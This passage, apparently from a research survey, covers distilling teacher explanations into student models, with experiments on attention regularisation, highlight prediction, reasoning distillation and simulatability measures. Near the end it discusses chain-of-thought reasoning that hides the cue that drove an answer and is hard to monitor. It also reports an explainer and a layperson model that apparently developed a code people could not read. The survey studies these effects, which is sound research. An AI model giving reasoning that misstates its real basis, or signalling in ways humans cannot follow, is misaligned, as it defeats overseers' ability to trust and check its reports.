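Here |*e*| is the number of pairs, φₖ is a phrase in the question and πₖ is its partner in the passage. The term *a*[φₖ → πₖ] is the last layer's attention from the tokens of φₖ to those of πₖ, averaged over the heads and over the tokens of φₖ. This average is at most 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative. The minus sign is therefore correct this time, and the loss falls as the attention rises.

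For example, if "mabel" gives "Mabel Pines" 0.20 of its attention and "gravity falls" gives its partner 0.05, the average is 0.125 and the loss is 2.08λ. If both rise to 0.50, the loss falls to 0.69λ. Unlike a target distribution, the loss doesn't prescribe how the attention should divide between "Mabel" and "Pines". But it is much more specific about where the attention should come from, and students trained with it scored higher than those trained with the divergence.

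The loss averages the attention over the pairs before taking the logarithm, so the student can neglect one pair and make up for it with another. With two pairs, attention of 0.90 on one and none on the other gives the same loss as 0.45 on both. Taking the logarithm for each pair before averaging would prevent this, because a single neglected pair would make the loss very large. But it would also make the loss less tolerant of a wrong annotation.

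### Choosing the weight, the layers and the schedule

If λ is too small, the target has little effect on the student. If it is too large, the student matches the target but reproduces the teacher's answers less well. Researchers have no theory for choosing the right value, so they try several and keep the one that does best on held-out data.

*Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* settled on a weight of 4, while Harvey and colleagues fixed it at 1, noting that tuning might do slightly better. Li and colleagues, who use an attention penalty as well as direct copying, tried 0.3, 1 and 3 and got accuracies of 84.7, 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. The largest value did best, so the optimum may be higher still. Li and colleagues suggest that a stronger penalty teaches useful attention sooner, so that it can guide more of the learning.

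The best weight also depends on the quality of the target. Fernandes and colleagues set it to 5 when the target came from the teacher's attention and to 0.2 when it came from gradients, because smaller values worked better for gradients. Presumably a poor target does less damage when the penalty is weak. The difference in weights makes attribution methods harder to compare, because a method used with a weight of 0.2 can have little effect on the student, good or bad. Using the same weight for all methods would also favour whichever method it suited.

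These numbers mean nothing without the exact way the program adds up the loss. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, wanted to use the penalty of Li and colleagues on a smaller vision transformer with 12 layers. Li and colleagues add up the penalties of the layers and multiply the sum by 3. Ponnock's program takes the mean over the layers, which is a twelfth of the sum:

$$3\sum_{l=1}^{12}\mathrm{KL}_l \;=\; 36\times\frac{1}{12}\sum_{l=1}^{12}\mathrm{KL}_l$$

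A weight of 3 on the sum is therefore equivalent to a weight of 36 on the mean. Copying the 3 into Ponnock's program would make the penalty twelve times too weak. Ponnock checked the conversion by computing the gradients of both versions on random attention scores. They differed by at most 5.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is rounding error.

Li and colleagues normally penalise 18 layers, so their total is equivalent to a weight of 54 on the mean. In this conversion, Ponnock chose to keep the strength per layer the same, and with fewer layers the total penalty was smaller relative to the classification loss. The choice between summing and averaging also matters for heads and token positions. A program that also averages over the entries of each distribution divides the penalty by the length of the text, so a 300-token review is penalised much less than a ten-token comment.

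Li and colleagues use the cross-entropy, −Σ *t*ᵢ ln *a*ᵢ, where others use the divergence. In the five-word example, the cross-entropy is 2.303 and the divergence is 1.609. The difference of 0.693 depends only on the target, so the gradients are identical, as Ponnock points out, and the choice doesn't affect training. The reported loss values aren't comparable, though, and the cross-entropy stays above zero even when the student matches a soft target perfectly.

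Studies differ in which layers they penalise. Pruthi and colleagues penalise only the last, as do Arib and colleagues. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) trained a model that reads both images and text, and got its best results on a line-intersection task by penalising every layer, with the heads averaged within each. Accuracy was lower when it penalised only the last layer (65.4 per cent) or five selected heads (64.8 per cent). Li and colleagues got their best result, 85.5 per cent, by penalising the first 21 of 24 layers, compared with 85.3 per cent for the first 18 and 85.1 per cent for all 24. Their teacher had learned to reconstruct missing parts of images, and they suspect that its top layers attend in ways that suit reconstruction better than classification.

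These differences are small, but the reasoning behind them is useful. A teacher with the same design as the student has an attention map for every layer, so applying the penalty to many layers gives the student more information, provided the teacher's task is similar. A human highlight marks only the words that mattered to the final decision. Applying it to the early layers would interfere with work such as connecting "not" to the word it negates, so it suits the later layers better.

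The simplest schedule is to keep λ constant, since the pull already weakens as the student approaches the target. In Ponnock's runs, the average divergence fell from 1.67 to 0.03 within 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and stayed near 0.02 for the rest of training. Accuracy took much longer to level off, so a low attention loss doesn't mean the student has finished learning. Three runs that differed only in their random seeds were set to stop when accuracy levelled off, and did so after 145, 220 and 290 epochs.

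Ponnock's experiments suggest that if the penalty were switched off once the student's attention matched the teacher's, the match wouldn't last. Students that began with all of the teacher's weights, and so with its exact attention, trained without a penalty and ended at a divergence of 1.65, almost as far from the teacher as the penalised students were before training. Lowering λ gradually might keep more of the match while leaving the student some room to adapt its attention to the task.

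## Steering attention compared with outputting explanations

A student can also learn from highlights without a penalty on its attention. In multitask learning, it is trained to output both the teacher's answer and the teacher's highlights. The two tasks share most of the network, so learning to find the important words may also help the student answer.

Pruthi and colleagues compared the two methods. Their multitask student is a BERT encoder with two outputs. A linear classifier reads the CLS vector and gives the answer. A linear-chain conditional random field (CRF), a standard model for labelling sequences, reads the vectors of the other tokens and labels each one as highlighted or not. Training minimises the sum of two losses over the *n* training texts:

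$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i;\theta)+\log p(e_i\mid x_i;\phi,\theta)\Big]$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the teacher's answer to the text *x*ᵢ, and *e*ᵢ is the highlight, written as a row of ones and zeros. θ are the encoder's parameters, and φ are the CRF's extra parameters. Both terms train the encoder, but only the second trains the CRF.

The CRF labels all tokens together. It scores each token for being marked and each pair of neighbouring labels, and a softmax over all possible labellings turns their total scores into probabilities. People mostly highlight phrases, so the CRF learns to favour unbroken runs. Suppose "couldn't", "be" and "more" have scores of 2, −0.5 and 2, and each pair of neighbours with the same label adds 1. Marking all three words scores 5.5 and leaving out "be" scores 4, so marking all three is about 4.5 times as probable, even though the negative score for "be" would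 leave it unmarked on its own.

This method needs no ε, no choice between forward and reverse KL, and no choice of heads. But the highlight term can be much larger than the answer term. If the student gives the correct label of each token in a 300-token review a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the highlight term is 31.6. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, the answer term is 0.51. The formula has no λ to correct this, so early training may mostly improve the highlights.

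### On the way to the decision, or beside it

Attention regularisation constrains part of the computation that produces the decision, because the last layer's attention determines what information goes into the CLS vector, which the classifier uses.

The loss on the second output trains the encoder to produce token vectors from which the CRF can find the marked words, but nothing makes the classifier use the same information. In BERT, the two outputs are even computed from different vectors.

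A student can highlight the same words as the annotator but base its answer on a different word. Suppose every negative review in the training set contains both "boring" and "refund", and the annotator highlights only "boring". Positive reviews have no highlights. The student's encoder gives each word a vector of two numbers. The first is 1 for "boring", the second is 1 for "refund", and both are otherwise 0. The student averages the vectors in a review and answers "negative" if the second number of the average is above 0.1. It highlights any word whose own first number is above 0.5.

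| Review | Average vector | Student's answer | Student's highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| boring film, want refund | (0.25, 0.25) | negative | boring |
| lovely film, would rewatch | (0, 0) | positive | none |
| boring film, weak acting | (0.25, 0) | positive | boring |

The first two reviews are in the training set, and the student gets both the answers and the highlights right, so neither loss changes it much. On the third review, which is new, it highlights "boring" but calls the review positive.

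Suppose the student takes an attention-weighted sum instead of an average, and the attention penalty has brought the attention weight of "boring" to 0.97 and that of each other word to 0.01. The sum for the first review is (0.97, 0.01), so the old rule fails on it. Lowering the threshold could repair the rule, but training changes the classifier's weight for "boring" 97 times as fast as its weight for "refund", because the gradient on each weight of a linear classifier is proportional to the number it multiplies. The student will end up relying almost entirely on "boring" and get the third review right.

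Unlike the example, a real transformer mixes information between words in its earlier layers, so even well-placed attention doesn't prove that the student uses the highlighted word.

Classifiers rely on words that no annotator would mark. In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a BERT classifier that labelled a review of the 1940 film *The Saint Takes Over* positive with certainty. When they changed some names in the review and replaced "1940" with "988", the classifier labelled it negative with 80 per cent confidence, although it still described the film as "very enjoyable".

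Their own model has a classifier and a CRF like the student above, but it also passes the predicted label to the CRF by adding a vector for that label to every token's vector. This lets the highlight depend on the answer, but to learn the teacher's reasons a student would need the answer to depend on the highlight, which it still doesn't. To change the classifier's behaviour, they instead alter names, places and numbers outside the highlights, keep the labels, and train on the altered reviews as well. Combined with small perturbations of the word vectors, this reduced the success rate of strong attacks from 96 to 27 per cent.

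Explanations written as sentences can also be unconnected to the answer. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) includes a case in which a model gave the same explanation whichever label the researchers assigned to the input. The explanation depended on the label only after the researchers added an extra loss term.

But a model's label and its explanation are sometimes linked. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested models that gave both, based on T5, a network that produces all its outputs as text. They checked whether noise in the input affected the label and the explanation in similar ways, and whether the same input words mattered to both. The models did well on both tests, for commonsense questions and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wiegreffe and colleagues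 treat such an association as necessary for a faithful explanation, but it isn't sufficient, because two outputs can depend on the same words through different computations.

### Students without attention

Attention regularisation needs a student with an attention mechanism, whereas the second output needs only a vector for each token. A bidirectional LSTM, for example, reads a text one token at a time in both directions, keeping a running summary as it goes. It has no attention weights to penalise, but it can still learn to label tokens.

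Pruthi and colleagues trained a student on 4,000 film reviews labelled by its BERT teacher. Its simulation accuracy was 71.1 per cent without highlights and 78.1 per cent when it also learned to predict highlights, the tokens that received most of the teacher's attention. Random highlights gave 75.8 per cent, so about two thirds of the gain may come from having a second task rather than from information about the teacher. With 8,000 reviews, accuracy was 85.1 per cent without highlights, 88.3 per cent with the teacher's highlights and 86.4 per cent with random ones, so random highlights still accounted for about 40 per cent of a smaller gain.

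### Film reviews highlighted by people

For the comparison with human teachers, Pruthi and colleagues used film reviews in which people had highlighted the passages that would encourage or discourage someone from seeing the film. The students were BERT models. They learned from the true labels, so simulation accuracy here is the same as ordinary accuracy (in per cent):

| Training reviews | No highlights | Multitask learning | Attention regularisation |
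|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 81.5 |
| 900 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| 1,200 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 |

With attention regularisation, 600 highlighted reviews were slightly more useful than 1,200 reviews without highlights. Highlighting a review was therefore about as useful as labelling another one, so the better use of a fixed budget depends on what each costs.

Multitask learning did not help with 600 reviews and gained only 1.0 and 1.4 points at the larger sizes. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the additional task, since the student needs examples to learn to label tokens. The CRF starts untrained, while BERT already has working attention that the penalty only has to redirect. The advantage of attention regularisation over multitask learning roughly halved with each increase in training set size, from 6.3 points to 3.1 and then 1.5. Multitask learning might catch up with a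 few thousand reviews, though three training set sizes are too few to extrapolate from confidently.

To check that the content of the highlights mattered, Pruthi and colleagues removed each human mark with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They trained students on the remaining highlights with attention regularisation. Accuracy fell as they removed more marks, with a correlation of −0.72. This test only deletes marks, so it doesn't show what happens when an annotator marks the wrong words.

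Results with the BERT teacher suggest that poorly chosen highlights harm multitask learning less than attention regularisation. With 2,000 reviews and the teacher's attention as the source of highlights, multitask learning reached a simulation accuracy of 94.4 per cent, slightly below attention regularisation. When the highlights were the top 20 per cent of tokens by gradient norm, multitask students scored 92.9 per cent, compared with 92.6 without highlights, while attention-regularised students scored two points lower than students without highlights. This fits the difference between the methods, since a multitask student can learn to output a poor highlight without using it for the answer, whereas a student made to attend to the wrong words gives its classifier worse information.

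### Questions and answers

The human highlights for question answering were the pairs of matching phrases described earlier, such as "mabel" in a question and "Mabel Pines" in the passage. For attention regularisation and multitask learning, Pruthi and colleagues marked every token that belonged to any pair, which discarded the pairing. Only the attention alignment loss used it. They scored the students by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one:

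| Training examples | No highlights | Multitask learning | Attention regularisation | Attention alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.9 | 29.7 | 31.2 | 37.3 |
| 1,500 | 43.7 | 42.7 | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| 2,500 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 52.6 | 54.0 |

With 500 examples, the alignment loss raised the score by 8.4 points, compared with 2.3 for ordinary attention regularisation. Most of the useful information was apparently in how words were paired with parts of the question. A student trained to attend to "Mabel Pines" still has to learn which part of the question the name corresponds to. A second output could in principle predict these pairs too, but a CRF that labels each token as marked or unmarked can't represent them.

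The gain from the alignment loss fell to 5.0 points as the number of examples grew to 2,500, but the gain from ordinary attention regularisation rose from 2.3 to 3.6 points. Pruthi and colleagues report that the gains shrink with more examples, which is therefore true of the alignment loss but not of ordinary attention regularisation. Multitask learning made almost no difference at any size. They suspect that it needs more than the 2,500 annotated examples they had.

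A model teacher allowed them to use more data. This teacher was based on SpanBERT, a relative of BERT that learns to predict whole stretches of text, and other researchers had trained it to produce answers and phrase pairs jointly. The students' F1 scores were:

| Training examples | No highlights | Attention regularisation | Attention alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25.0 | 27.6 | 32.9 |
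| 1,000 | 37.7 | 42.8 | 46.9 |
| 4,000 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 55.5 |
| 16,000 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 62.2 |

The alignment loss improved the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 examples and by a peak of 9.2 points with 1,000, but the gain had practically vanished at 16,000. With that many answers, the student can presumably learn the pairing without help. The highlights therefore reduced the number of examples the student needed but didn't improve its final performance.

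The SpanBERT teacher learned to produce its phrase pairs as a task alongside answering, so the pairs may not show how it found its answers. They still helped the students, because knowing which phrases refer to the same thing is useful in itself.

### Reasoning written before the answer

A language model can also write out its reasoning and then give its answer. This differs from a second output because the model generates text one token at a time, and each new token can depend on everything before it. With *e* for a highlight and *r* for the written reasoning, the probabilities are:

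$$\text{Second output: } p(y\mid x)\,p(e\mid x)\qquad\qquad \text{Reasoning first: } p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)$$

The reasoning appears in the last factor, so it can influence the answer, as attention can, but the model may still not use the reasoning.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) used the second-output design in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, an influential early study of learning from written reasoning. They prompted PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, to produce labels with written reasons, then trained much smaller T5 students on both. A prefix on each input sets whether the student outputs the label or the reasons, and the loss is the label loss plus λ times the loss on the reasons. At test time, the student outputs only the label, so it has no written reasons to draw on.

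Hsieh and colleagues also trained students to write the reasons and then the label in one sequence. With students of 220 million parameters, accuracy was (in per cent):

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Reasons, then label | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Separate outputs | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

The first two datasets test whether one sentence follows from another, CQA tests common sense, and SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems. Separate outputs did best on all four. A student this small probably makes many reasoning mistakes, which can lead to a wrong answer when it reasons first.

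Multitask learning was more useful here than in the experiments with highlights. One reason may be that written reasons can contain information that isn't in the input. For a question about carpeting a room, PaLM can write that area is length times width, while a highlight can only mark the two measurements. Hsieh and colleagues considered giving the student the reasons as input, but the large model would then have to write them for every new question. Reasons supplied at test time could also give away the answer.

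Larger students now commonly reason before answering, and some depend heavily on that reasoning. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studied students of 7 to 32 billion parameters trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned long written reasoning through reinforcement learning. It compared each model's answers to multiple-choice questions before and after reasoning. The distilled students changed their answer 65 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24 per cent for models that had themselves learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The students were also much less certain before reasoning, so many of the changes probably replaced a guess with a considered answer.

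A student can still give an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained students on correct answers with either correct or deliberately incorrect reasoning. Each piece of reasoning named the type of question and the relevant fact in the text, and the incorrect version named the wrong type and the wrong fact. One question asked where a man had worked during his time at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A student trained on incorrect reasoning cited his job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". Accuracy across datasets was mixed (in per cent):

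| Dataset and student | No reasoning | Correct reasoning | Incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen 1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen 1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen 1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Students trained on correct reasoning beat those trained on incorrect reasoning in four of the seven comparisons, and beat those trained without reasoning in only two. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the students learn the form of the reasoning and ignore its meaning. In two of the students trained on incorrect reasoning, a statistical test found no connection between the correctness of the reasoning and that of the answer. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the two are independent, but failing to find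 a connection doesn't show that there is none. The tasks are short look-ups that a student can often do without reasoning, so the result may not carry over to long mathematical problems.

Even reasoning that affects the answer can be unfaithful. Researchers often test for this by adding a cue to the question, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D", and looking at cases where the model switches to the suggested answer. Faithful reasoning should then acknowledge the cue. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. R1, the teacher of the distilled students above, therefore still failed to acknowledge the cue's influence in about two cases out of five.

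Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave the same kind of cue to the distilled students and measured their confidence after each reasoning step. In two of the smaller students, reasoning that never acknowledged the cue often still led them towards the suggested answer. Removing or altering the reasoning would probably change such an answer, so that kind of test can show that a model uses its reasoning, but not that the reasoning is complete. Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran tests like this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), adding mistakes to the reasoning or rephrasing it, and found that how much models depended on it varied widely between tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits key factors.

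Much of the work from 2026 is about choosing reasoning that a particular student can learn from. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) distinguishes correct reasoning from reachable reasoning, in which the student could plausibly have produced every step itself. If the steps are too different from the student's own, small deviations build up over a long solution until the student is in a situation it never encountered in training. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures reachability by showing the student part of a correct solution and recording how often it can finish the rest. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) repairs the student's own attempts instead of having it copy the teacher's. It uses the repaired reasoning only as a teaching target and does not claim that it reflects any model's computation.

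Some researchers also edit the teacher's reasoning before the student sees it. *Compress-Distill* (2026) shortens the reasoning to save computation and checks the shortened versions separately, because a student would learn to imitate errors such as a dropped case or an invented number even if the final answer was right. Many commercial models don't show their reasoning at all. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct the hidden reasoning from the visible response, and cautions that a more accurate student doesn't prove the reconstruction matches the original.

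*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) examines what a distilled student has learned from its teacher's reasoning by comparing the probabilities that the teacher, the untrained student and the distilled student assign to each sentence the distilled student writes. A sentence that is likely for the teacher but unlikely for the untrained student probably came from the teacher. This method traces the wording of the reasoning, but the student's answer may depend on something other than that reasoning.

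## Measuring what the student gained

Pruthi and colleagues measure what a teacher's highlights are worth by how much simulation accuracy a student gains from training with them:

$$\text{gain}=A(f_{\text{with}},f_T)-A(f_{\text{without}},f_T)$$

The student's film reviews all come from the teacher's test set, so the teacher didn't train on them. A model usually makes fewer mistakes on its own training data, so reviews from the teacher's training set would give the student few mistakes to learn from.

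The formula doesn't limit what an explanation may contain. A list of all the teacher's weights would let a student reproduce every answer without making the teacher any easier to understand. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allow only explanations that people can read, such as marked words, and also include students that couldn't copy the teacher's weights because their design is different.

### Keeping highlights out of the test

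The student does not see the highlights during the test because they can encode the answer, as in the earlier example of a teacher that marks the first or second word. Pruthi and colleagues use a version of this scheme as a control. Their trivial highlights mark the first 10 per cent of tokens in every positive review and the next 10 per cent in every negative one.

Faithful highlights also give away the answer. A reader who sees only "dreadfully boring" can guess the verdict without knowing anything about the teacher. A test that shows highlights therefore can't easily distinguish a good explanation from one that only reveals the answer.

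In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) use a test of this kind. An explainer picks a few words from a text and passes them to a "layperson", a simple linear model that receives only those words. The score is how often the layperson gives the same answer as the classifier. With ten words from each IMDb review, the two agreed 67.3 per cent of the time for random words, 86.3 per cent for words chosen by gradients and 93.1 per cent for words chosen by attention.

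Pruthi and colleagues object that their trivial highlights would score perfectly here. This is true of one of their examples, since an explainer could send a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. It doesn't seem to be true of the other, which relies on telling the first tenth of a review from the second, because this layperson receives the words without their positions.

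To guard against such codes, Treviso and Martins banned very common words from the messages when they trained an explainer and a layperson together, and by the end of training they hid the classifier's answer from the explainer 80 per cent of the time. This seems to have worked on film reviews, where human readers recovered the answer from the chosen words 96.8 per cent of the time and the machine layperson 98.5 per cent. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the machine recovered the answer 93.5 per cent of the time and people only 58.0 per cent. This gap suggests that the two models had learned a code that people couldn't read.

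Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, also show explanations at test time, but try to correct for leakage. Their simulator, a T5 model, predicts another model's answer from the text alone, from the explanation alone and from both. An explanation leaks if the simulator can get the answer from the explanation alone. They compute the gain from adding the explanation to the text, separately for leaking and non-leaking examples, and give the two groups equal weight:

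$$\mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac12\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}}+\text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

They can't discard the leaking examples, because people's explanations leaked about 85 per cent of the time on one dataset and 97 per cent on the other.

Because the two groups count equally, the score can depend heavily on a single text when nearly every explanation leaks. Suppose a simulator is right on 80 per cent of 1,000 texts without explanations, and 999 of the explanations state the answer. The gain in the leaking group is then about 20 points. The non-leaking group has one text, whose gain can only be −100, 0 or 100, so the final score is about −40, 10 or 60. Even 10 would look respectable, since human explanations scored 4.3 and 14.7 on the two datasets. If all 1,000 leak, the score is undefined, as Pruthi and colleagues point out.

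Hiding the explanations avoids these problems but also changes what the test measures. An explanation shown with a new text only has to clarify that one decision, while one shown in training helps only if it contains something that applies to other texts. If a teacher called one review positive because of an actor's name that appears nowhere else, highlighting the name would fully explain that decision but teach the student almost nothing. A small gain therefore doesn't prove that the highlights were wrong.

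Researchers haven't settled on one approach. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a separate student for each explanation method, much as Pruthi and colleagues do, but it still adds the explanations to the unseen test texts.

### Seven attribution methods compared

Pruthi and colleagues compared seven attribution methods on IMDb reviews, using the top 10 per cent of tokens from each. As controls, they used no highlights, random highlights and trivial highlights. The table gives simulation accuracy in per cent for two of their students, a BERT model trained with attention regularisation and a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) trained with multitask learning.

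| Highlights | BERT, 1,000 reviews | BERT, 2,000 | BiLSTM, 4,000 | BiLSTM, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 92.4 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Trivial | 82.8 | 88.3 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Gradient norm | 91.6 | 92.4 | 77.3 | 86.9 |
| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 85.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 93.4 | 74.8 | 86.1 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 93.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 |
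| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

For the BERT student, the teacher's attention was clearly the best source of highlights. A student trained on 1,000 reviews with these highlights agreed with the teacher more often than one trained on 2,000 reviews without highlights. Integrated gradients came second: 1,000 reviews with its highlights led to exactly the same agreement as 2,000 without. LIME and the two plain gradient methods made almost no difference.

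Trivial highlights lowered the BERT student's accuracy by 8.7 points with 1,000 reviews and 4.3 with 2,000. Their target always lies in the first fifth of the review, so the penalty pulls the student's attention towards the opening, whatever it contains. Random highlights reduced accuracy much less, presumably because they favour no particular part of the text.

Some of the gains may not be specific to this teacher. The teacher is right about 93.5 per cent of reviews, so a student that judged every review correctly would agree with it 93.5 per cent of the time. Highlights that taught the student more about film reviews in general could raise agreement to that level. To reach 95.2 per cent, the student with attention highlights must also have repeated the teacher's mistakes on at least 1.7 per cent of reviews, about a quarter of the 6.5 per cent that the teacher gets wrong. The student with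 integrated gradients reached 93.6 per cent, which requires almost no shared mistakes. Both students may have copied more mistakes than these minimums. Measuring agreement separately on the reviews that the teacher got wrong would show how much of each gain is specific to the teacher.

### Whether the loss favours attention

Pruthi and colleagues point out that attention highlights also helped the BiLSTM, which has no attention to regularise. This is their reply to the concern that the teacher's attention might be expected to make the best target, because attention regularisation trains the student's attention.

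This shows that attention highlights can help without the attention loss, but not that they remain the best. With 4,000 reviews, layer conductance and integrated gradients both did better. The results for other students suggest where attention's lead comes from (simulation accuracy in per cent):

| Student and method | Reviews | None | Attention | Best other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention regularisation | 2,000 | 92.6 | 95.2 | 93.6 |
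| BERT, multitask | 4,000 | 93.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| BiLSTM with attention, attention regularisation | 2,000 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 85.5 |
| BiLSTM with attention, multitask | 4,000 | 85.8 | 87.4 | 87.3 |
| BiLSTM without attention, multitask | 4,000 | 71.1 | 78.1 | 79.5 |

The objection is wrong that the loss is responsible for attention's lead. Attention leads by at least 1.5 points in both BERT students, including the one that learns through multitask learning, but has no real lead in any of the BiLSTM students, even the one trained with attention regularisation. It seems to matter that the teacher is also a BERT model. Two networks that start from the same pretrained weights probably organise their attention in similar ways, which would make the teacher's attention unusually easy for the student to imitate or predict. Attention's first place therefore still depends partly on the choice of student.

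The BiLSTM without attention is also weak evidence because random highlights gave it much of the same gain. With 4,000 reviews, trivial highlights did even better, coming within a point of attention. They also beat the student without highlights by 6.3 points, although Pruthi and colleagues conclude that they don't beat it. The student has to know the answer to predict a trivial highlight, so the second output probably just trains it on the answer again.

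Pruthi and colleagues mark DeepLIFT's gain, to 74.8 per cent, as statistically significant, but not the larger gain of either control. Either the control runs varied much more than the others, or the marking is incomplete. The evidence is better with 8,000 reviews, where trivial highlights added only 0.6 points and attention clearly beat both controls.

### Checking the measure itself

A good measure should give lower scores to worse highlights, and the test in which Pruthi and colleagues deleted human marks at random suggests this one does. The correlation of −0.72 means a straight line accounts for about half the variation in accuracy (0.72² ≈ 0.52). But deleting marks doesn't test how the measure responds to different choices of words, which is mainly how attribution methods differ.

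The ranking of methods should also stay much the same when the student changes. Pruthi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares how two rankings order each pair of methods. It is 1 if the rankings order every pair the same way, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Comparison | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Attention regularisation and multitask learning, same student | 0.64 |
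| Different students, attention regularisation | 0.65 |
| Different students, multitask learning | 0.47 |
| All 21 pairs of student and learning method | 0.52 |

With no ties, a τ of 0.52 means that two rankings agree on about 76 per cent of pairs. Pruthi and colleagues call the agreement high, but it varies widely between models. The 0.64 is the average of 0.89 for the BiLSTM with attention, 0.69 for the larger version of BERT and only 0.35 for the smaller one. The measure seems better at finding the best methods than at ordering the rest. For the smaller BERT, attention came first and integrated gradients second with both learning methods, but DeepLIFT came fourth with attention regularisation and tied for last with trivial highlights under multitask learning.

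They also trained the BiLSTM with attention under five combinations of settings, such as learning rate and network size, and reported an average τ of 0.95. The ranks they published don't support such a high figure. Comparing the first three of the four additional combinations gives coefficients of 0.77, 0.64 and 0.49. Even if the other seven comparisons agreed perfectly, the average would be only 0.89. Attention and integrated gradients still ranked near the top in most combinations.

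Pruthi and colleagues also checked whether two measures from the ERASER benchmark, a collection of tests for explanations, rank the methods similarly to simulation accuracy. Sufficiency is the drop in the teacher's confidence when it is given only the marked words, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when it is given everything except the marked words, so higher is better. Across all students and learning methods, the rankings by these measures had an average τ of 0.39 with the rankings by simulation accuracy, and single comparisons ranged from −0.06 to 0.76.

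LIME accounts for much of the disagreement. It came first on both ERASER measures, with a sufficiency of 0.06 and a comprehensiveness of 0.32, compared with 0.11 and 0.28 for attention, yet its highlights did not help the BERT student. Pruthi and colleagues point out that LIME fits its scores to texts with words missing, the same kind of texts these measures use. The teacher never trained on such texts, so its predictions on them may be a poor guide to how it processes whole reviews. But LIME may also have found words that decided the teacher's predictions on individual reviews but recurred too rarely to teach the student anything.

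### People as students

Pruthi and colleagues also tried their test on people. They divided 30 crowdworkers into three groups and showed each worker 60 reviews. Forty came with the teacher's answers and highlights, and the workers had to guess the teacher's answers to the other 20, which had no highlights. To stop workers from simply judging the reviews for themselves, the researchers chose reviews so that the teacher got half of them wrong, so a worker who always judged correctly would score about 50 per cent.

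The group with LIME highlights scored 68 per cent on average, the group with attention highlights 69, and the group with random highlights 75. None of the differences was statistically significant. The *p*-value for attention against random highlights was 0.14, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven if the type of highlight had no effect.

The study was too small to show whether highlights helped people a little, made no difference or even confused them. If the groups were the same size, each made 200 guesses, and the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, before allowing for some workers being better than others. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 2.6 points, like the one attention gave the BERT student with 2,000 reviews, each group would need roughly 5,000 guesses, or 250 workers.

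The choice of method does affect how well people predict a classifier's answer when they see the highlights at test time. Treviso and Martins showed people five words from each of 200 IMDb reviews. These readers recovered the classifier's answer 89 per cent of the time from words chosen by attention and 74 per cent of the time from words chosen by gradients. This is far easier than learning from 40 examples how a model behaves, since the readers only had to recognise whether the words sounded positive.

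### Language models as students

Researchers now often replace the student with a large language model that reads examples and explanations in its prompt, without further training. *ConSim* (2025) shows such a model some of a classifier's answers with explanations, then asks it to predict the classifier's answers to new texts. This keeps the explanations out of the test, as Pruthi and colleagues recommend, and lets researchers compare many methods with few resources.

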